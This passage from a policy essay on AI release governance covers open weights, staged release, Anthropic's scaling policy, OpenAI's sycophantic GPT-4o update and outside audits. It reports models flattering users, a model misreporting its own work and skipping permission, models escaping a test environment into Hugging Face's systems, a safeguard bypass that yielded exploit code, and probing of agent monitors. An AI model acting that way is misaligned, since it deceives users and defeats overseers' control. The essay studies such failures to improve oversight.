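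A hosted model can also behave differently from what a tester assumes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's answers to certain requests without telling the users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). A tester who received a weakened answer could have mistaken it for the best the model could do. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its system card, but outsiders would have had trouble discovering it on their own.

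Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. The senators accepted this argument and agreed that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses more readily in an open model than in a closed one. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, still thought their letter threatened open development. In the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he argued that officials are nervous about anything harder to control, and that companies selling closed models would sometimes like their open competitors to disappear. His point about motives is a reason to examine closed developers' safety arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

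The main argument against open weights is that a developer cannot undo a mistake. If OpenAI learned that its hosted model approved ibuprofen for people on warfarin, it could correct the model for every customer at once. The developer of a downloadable model could publish a better version, but a pharmacy might keep using the old one without knowing about the fault. Someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version and remove its safeguards. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, but its developers cannot see who is breaking it.

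A developer can also publish weights while saying little about how it made them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models as open weights. He classes OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia as open source. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between the two because the company releases much, but not all, of the data.

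Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data. An outsider with a copy of Llama can discover that it repeats a stereotype or a false medical claim, but may never learn which training texts caused this. Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that most closed developers are just as secretive about data and let outsiders examine less, so an open-weight model is easier to investigate than a closed one with the same documentation. But publishing weights or a system card does not oblige the developer to answer anyone's questions.

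### Open and restricted models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the best public closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

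Other estimates of the gap vary with the test. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of about four months from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. All these comparisons may understate the lead of closed developers, because they hold back stronger models.

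Anthropic's Mythos models are a recent example of a staged release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided against general release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model through an API, and only for cybersecurity.

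Anthropic later gave about 150 more organisations access. In June, less than three months after the first stage, it released a public version called Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public and restricted lines have continued side by side, apart from an interruption when the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the November versions share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2.

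On Solaiman's gradient, this is a staged release through a gated API. With GPT-2, OpenAI released successively larger models and finally let everyone download the largest. Anthropic has instead kept the weights private and widened access according to who the users are and which safeguards apply to them, so one model can occupy two places on the gradient at once.

The first stage was meant to give defenders a head start in repairing software. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind on cybersecurity, such a head start can last only about that long, however well Anthropic guards its own model.

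Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos Preview, a model that hardly anyone could use, whereas Meta said little about LLaMA, which soon became available to everyone. But the system card described the training data only briefly, as a proprietary mix of public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also retains customers' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic vets applicants itself, so a researcher who wants to examine the model without all of Fable's safeguards must first apply to the company that developed it.

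## What evidence should be able to stop a release?

A developer can run dozens of tests on a model and still release it after bad results, because many tests only inform the decision and managers weigh the scores against everything else. A test is blocking if the developer has agreed in advance not to release a model that fails it.

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model finds that a new version gives unsafe answers to one in ten questions about blood thinners. If the test is only advisory, a manager can decide that the new version's better writing outweighs the unsafe answers. If it is a blocking test with a limit of one in a hundred, the developer has to repair the new version, restrict it or keep the old one.

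*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes how to design a test that can inform a release decision. The evaluator starts with the decision, then works out how harm might occur, which abilities a model would need to cause it, and what level of ability counts as dangerous. In the paper's example, someone must decide whether to release a model that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Setting the danger threshold is easy to put off, but a developer that waits for the test results will be choosing the threshold with a launch date in mind.

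### Tying release to dangerous abilities

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers use such tests to make decisions about both training and release. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they wanted two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do such harm, for example by breaking into computer systems, manipulating people or helping to build weapons. Alignment evaluations check whether it would tend to use its abilities to cause harm, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

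"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a rule of thumb that puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself. Before releasing such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

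The tests would run throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller models for early warnings. It would test the new model at intervals during training, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. Before release, it would decide whether to go ahead and with what restrictions, and it would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a launch date, because that would make it harder to act on a bad result.

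They wrote that the results should "inform (or bind)" these decisions, which leaves open whether a failed test must stop anything. But they suggested that risky training runs might eventually need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

A failed test is better evidence than a passed one, because tests can miss what a model is able to do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance, so earlier tests would have understated its abilities. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues warned that trusting evaluations too much could lead developers to release risky models.

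They also left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, which they thought existing tests could handle.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

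Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The policy also changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which included software that blocks requests related to chemical and biological weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, without the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

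1. The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
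2. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
3. One company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers, and judged that nobody could currently meet it.

These reasons stemmed from a worry about competition. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

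Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears.

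In that situation Anthropic can go ahead. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends largely on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

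### What the critics objected to

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some of them now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

Williams and Freund thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, but few people would react the same way to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release.

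But the old promise was weaker than it looked. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. The policy also gave the company a reason to overlook danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and ended up preferring an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

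They are probably right about what Anthropic would have done. Still, the change makes its test results less binding, since even a clear finding of danger now starts a discussion that the company can settle in its own favour. A voluntary policy is also easy to rewrite, and by 26 May Anthropic had reached version 3.3.

### The GPT-4o update

Frameworks for catastrophic risk have little to do with most release decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later the company published a detailed account of how this happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

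OpenAI described these checks on new models:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | A rough guide to how useful the model would be |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's published principles | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off | Advice, which managers could overrule |
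| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure | Blocking |
| Tests of deception and invented facts | Whether the model misleads people | OpenAI gave no results | Mainly tracking progress over time |
| Catastrophic-risk tests and attacks by expert testers | Weapons, hacking and ways around the safeguards | OpenAI did not say whether it ran them | For the most advanced models or risky new products |
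| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it | A guide to what users prefer |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

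The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why approval ratings favoured flattery

Near the end of training, OpenAI has a model write replies and scores them with several reward signals, which measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. It then trains the model to give more of the kinds of reply that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

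An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible reply praises the plan and another explains the risks. The main reward signal gives the flattering reply 5 out of 10 and the candid one 8. Users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 9 to 5. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the candid reply wins:

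- Flattering: (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 9) = 5.8
- Candid: (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 5) = 7.4

If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5, although neither reply has changed. OpenAI believed that its changes had similarly combined to weaken the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

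The trial with users could not correct this, because it relied on much the same evidence as the new signal. Training had made the model better at winning approval, and users in the trial then approved of it. People also rate a reply when they read it, long before they find out what happens to the restaurant.

OpenAI's published principles discouraged flattery, but no other part of its release process tested for it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, so they were not designed for cases where someone asks for advice in good faith and gets flattery.

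### When scores and testers disagree

In a blog post (2025) on OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers. That seems right, although the scores did not necessarily contradict the testers. The automated tests covered conversation, personality, mathematics and coding, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A model could do well on all of them and still flatter people, so the good results were not a reason to dismiss the testers' unease.

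This suggests that when experienced testers are uneasy, the developer should check whether any existing score measures what troubles them. If none does, it should hold the release until someone has investigated the concern. In this case, OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts describing foolish plans and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed them.

Giving every tester a veto would go too far, because in a large team somebody will dislike almost any change. Some of the complaints about GPT-4o, for example, were about style. A vague worry is a good reason to investigate for a few days, but not to abandon a model permanently.

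In April 2025, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the people testing its ChatGPT update. The update would go out unless they could show what was wrong with it, and they had only a feeling. It would have made more sense to put the burden on those who wanted to launch. Waiting would have done little harm, because users already had a working model and the update was supposed to be a subtle improvement. OpenAI could argue that it was able to reverse the update within a day. This does justify a lower standard of proof than for weights that anyone can download, but reversing the update could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

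It also matters who can stop a release. OpenAI wrote that "we decided" to launch, without naming a person or a team. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a safety group independent of the teams building the models and reporting directly to the company's leaders. Such a group could still be wrong or timid, but at least its members would not be judging their own product.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

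OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and users liked the model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

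The best public evidence on the main promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had aimed to launch in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at long tasks and at writing. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, that it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and that it had also become less honest, not always telling the truth about what it had or had not done. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

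These were behavioural faults in ordinary use. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) observed that the model did not seem to have developed a new tendency to go rogue. OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 poor results on deception helped to stop a launch, which was expensive for the company.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than the one about GPT-4o, because Astra had done badly on formal tests. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that testers' unease would be enough for it to hold back a model with good scores and happy users. Most of what is known about the cancellation comes from OpenAI, which set the standard and judged that the model had not met it.

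### Whether the developer should decide alone

In June 2026 the US government overruled a developer. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

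A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to hold off. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

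The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputed the importance of this. The company found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon report showed that a safeguard could be bypassed, but not that bypassing it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter had not explained its concern in any detail.

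The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

Anthropic and several partners also began to draft a common scale for judging how serious such a bypass is. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. No agreed scale existed before the models became unavailable. In its statement of 12 June 2026, Anthropic warned that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new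 ones, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness.

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could have early access to the most advanced models, but a White House official said the government does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

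### Arguments for and against a government veto

The basic argument for giving government the power to block releases is that a private company should not decide alone what risks everyone else must bear. Transformer accepted this argument while condemning how the government had acted. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause also support this power. A company that stops alone may only lose ground to less careful rivals, but a government can make all developers under its authority stop at the same threshold. While objecting to the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

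The June intervention was very different from that. It came after the release, when customers already depended on the models, and followed no published threshold. A Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

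Other objections would apply even to a more orderly system. RANE, which advises companies on political risk, argued that restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described a hypothetical scenario in which an administration secretly gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party.

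Favouritism was a plausible danger because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. Outsiders could not easily tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to punish the company. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action might have been legitimate. It wanted Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional right to overrule the decision.

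These conditions would make the government justify stopping a release, much as critics want developers to justify going ahead. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The threshold in the executive order also covers only hacking. It would not apply to a model that flattered its users or told a customer on warfarin to take ibuprofen, and the developer would still decide whether to release that model.

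## Who should check a developer's claims?

OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and announced the result. An audit gives some of this work to an independent examiner, who applies the criteria and reports the result to others. Accountants audit companies' books in this way, and New York City requires independent audits of companies that use AI in employment decisions.

A language model is harder to audit than a company's accounts because one model can be used in thousands of products, each with its own risks. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit that together cover the developer, its model and the products that people build on it.

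### Three layers of audit

| Layer | What the auditors examine | How they examine it | Access they need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | They review how the company manages risk, assemble a dated record of how it built the model, and map who is responsible for what | Documents, premises, staff and training data | A full report for the company's directors, with selected parts for regulators and firms that build products |
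| Model audit | The model after its initial training and before release | They test its performance, robustness, truthfulness and tendency to leak training data, and review the data itself | The same access to the model as the developer has, but not to the company's internal processes | A report on the model's abilities and limits |
| Application audit | A product that uses the model | They check that its purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then measure its effects on people before and after launch | Often just the product's replies and public documents | A public report, at least in summary, and records of the product's effects |

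Each audit provides information needed for another. The governance audit requires the developer to state the model's intended and prohibited uses. Application auditors can then check a product against that statement and against the weaknesses identified in the model audit. They send the developer their records of how the product affects people, and the developer should use these to revise the model and its documentation. The next governance audit checks whether the developer has a procedure for making these revisions.

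Mökander and colleagues wanted outsiders to carry out governance, model and application audits, because managers can ignore or collude with an auditor on their own staff. They also wanted developers to cooperate, since outsiders know too little to do the work alone. They proposed making governance and model audits compulsory for every developer and using application audits more selectively.

### A biased hiring tool

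An invented example shows how the layers would work together. A software firm rents a language model and builds a tool that reads job applications and advises recruiters whom to interview, but the tool favours men.

The governance auditors ask the developer how it chose its training text and who was responsible for testing the model for bias. They find that nobody was, and that the licence does not mention recruitment. After reading their report, the directors give one manager the job and change the licence to require anyone who uses the model to judge job applicants to test it for bias first.

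The model auditors find that the model associates engineering with men and nursing with women, and they trace part of this to the training text. They cannot tell whether the model discriminates unlawfully. Mökander and colleagues accept that what counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and varies between jurisdictions, so a model audit can expose only some of its causes. In their report, the auditors warn product builders about the stereotypes.

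The application auditors read the warning and submit 1,000 applications to the tool twice, once with a man's name on each and once with a woman's. The tool recommends 300 of the applications with men's names and 240 of those with women's names. An employment lawyer can assess a difference like that. The auditors also track who gets interviews after the launch, because recruiters may not follow the tool's recommendations. They send the figures to the developer, and at the next governance audit the responsible manager has to explain what the company did about them.

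Auditing the product alone would also have revealed the bias. But if 50 firms sold hiring tools that used the same model, each firm's auditors would have to discover the bias separately, and none of them could correct the model's training.

### What the three layers leave open

Mökander and colleagues concede that auditors lack good measures for some of the qualities they would test. TruthfulQA, for example, scores a model on 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

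Other harms have no technical remedy. A translator may lose work because a model translates well, and no auditor would count that as a fault. The proposal also assumes that only a few organisations can train large models. If models became cheap to build, or if every user had a personal version, there would be far too many to audit in this way.

A more serious gap is that Mökander and colleagues deliberately do not address who should conduct the audits or how to ensure that anyone acts on them. The auditors may recommend changes, but the developer decides whether to make them.

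### Six conditions for outside scrutiny

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) describes what outsiders would need to scrutinise the most capable models well. Part of its argument is that users, campaigners and policymakers cannot make good decisions about a model without reliable information, and should not have to rely on the developer for all of it. A developer may conceal what it knows, as tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. It may also avoid looking for problems, or look honestly and miss them.

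Anderljung and colleagues gave six conditions:

- **Access:** Outsiders can examine the model and its different versions, and know how the developer built and uses it.
- **Searching attitude:** They hunt for unknown problems as well as running standard tests, which a company can game in the way Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only during testing.
- **Proportionality:** A model gets more scrutiny if it is more capable, more novel or likely to affect more people.
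- **Independence:** The developer gives up some control over who the scrutineers are, how they earn their money, what they examine and whom they tell.
- **Resources:** They have enough time, money and computing power, unlike the officials whose rushed certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.
- **Expertise:** They know the relevant fields, which no single team can fully cover.

Auditors missed the fraud at Enron, an American energy company that later collapsed, because they were too close to its managers, had reasons not to criticise them and followed formulaic standards. Anderljung and colleagues warned that bad scrutiny of AI could similarly create a false sense of security.

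It is hard to find checkers who are both expert and independent, because the people who know the most about leading models have often worked for the companies that build them, or need those companies' permission to study them.

### What developers do with the findings

Publicity alone can sometimes get a fault fixed. Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved them after the researchers published the results.

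The public record for language models is much less encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings the researchers identified, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might amount to a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

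The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk and looked for a public response to each. A response counted if the company described a specific, proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

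The study is a poor measure of repairs, because a company may have repaired a fault quietly or announced a repair without crediting the people who found the problem. Its figures therefore do not show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the significant risks. They are a better measure of whether developers answer their critics in public.

One remedy is to make the company's response to findings part of the audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did about a finding and why, and send the record to the auditor and the body that oversees auditors. The auditor would then retest the product and check that the repair has not caused related problems. The public would receive a statement of the audit's overall result, scope and limitations.

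The proposal also covers products that involve more than one firm. For example, a pharmacy would learn how the model it rents performs in its own chatbot without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Under such a system, failing to disclose a serious finding would at least be a visible breach of the rules.

### Whether the claims are ready to audit

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Access alone would not ensure this, because an evaluator could spend a month in a developer's offices, read every document and report only that the developer's medical testing seemed thorough. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know how many questions the developer asked, how often the model failed and who marked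 the answers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raised the more basic objection that talk of verifying and auditing was premature, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra works with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, so she was partly questioning the role of her own field. She thought companies' claims about this risk were too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's claims covered all the important questions. There were also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test might mean only that training had taught the model to pass it.

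Cotra wanted evaluators to produce evidence before trying to certify anything. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test those hypotheses, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that worked, and scientists with no stake in the industry could help set standards.

Her argument is convincing for loss of control, but it applies less well to many ordinary products. For example, an auditor can already check a developer's claim that its model gives unsafe answers to fewer than one in 100 questions about blood thinners. The hiring tool can also be audited now.

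Some critics think that evaluation gives developers too much freedom. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves that a model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. This is a fair description of a system in which audits are voluntary and models are released by default. A law could instead forbid release until the developer had satisfied an auditor. But the auditor would need good evidence of safety, and according to Cotra nobody yet knows how to produce it for the most extreme risks.

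### METR at Anthropic

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, so they learn little about what happens inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which evaluators work at the developer's offices with access like an employee's. In the first trial, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

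In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators could not question the model involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A longer arrangement at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.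 In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica noted some limits on what METR could see.

The arrangement met some of Anderljung and colleagues' six conditions better than others:

| Condition | What METR had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use; a private version of Anthropic's risk report; about 15 interviews | Unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models |
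| Searching attitude | An open question and several ways of analysing the data, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate | No obvious gap |
| Proportionality | Eleven weeks on a serious question at a leading developer | Coverage of other risks, such as harm to users |
| Independence | No payment from Anthropic and freedom to publish its main conclusions | Control over redactions |
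| Resources | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and free use of Anthropic's models | The six months of scrutiny before release that Anderljung and colleagues recommended |
| Expertise | Experience in measuring what models can do | The wider range of specialists that a study of other risks would need |

Independence was the weakest point. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers, which is plausible because competitors would want evidence about how a company accelerates its research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Cotra had wanted readers to be able to check the reasoning for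 themselves, but the redactions kept them from checking much of it.

The arrangement still revealed something the public could not have learned from Anthropic's own report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

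In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers generally accept outside checks, with reservations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments may build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts". Companies' most obvious worry is that evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting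 what they can take off the premises.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary systems must protect the evaluator's private information as well as the developer's. If an evaluator sends hidden test questions to a developer's servers, for example, the developer could train its next model on them.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, so a company could not remove a finding just because it was unflattering. This is a sensible rule, but the METR report shows it may not be enough. A company could have a good reason for every redaction and still leave readers with little evidence. An official body authorized to see the full report could check those reasons without publishing the redacted information.

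Wider access also makes it more likely that someone will steal or leak a model. Anderljung and colleagues recommended controlled access through remote servers. Charnock and colleagues think sensitive work is safer at the developer's offices, where the company can use physical security. Choosing the arrangement carefully can reduce the risk, so the risk is a weak reason to refuse access.

Some developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties and expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. This is a weak objection to auditing, since finding improprieties is one of its purposes. But it suggests that voluntary audits will miss some of the worst cases, because the companies with the most to hide have a strong reason to decline.

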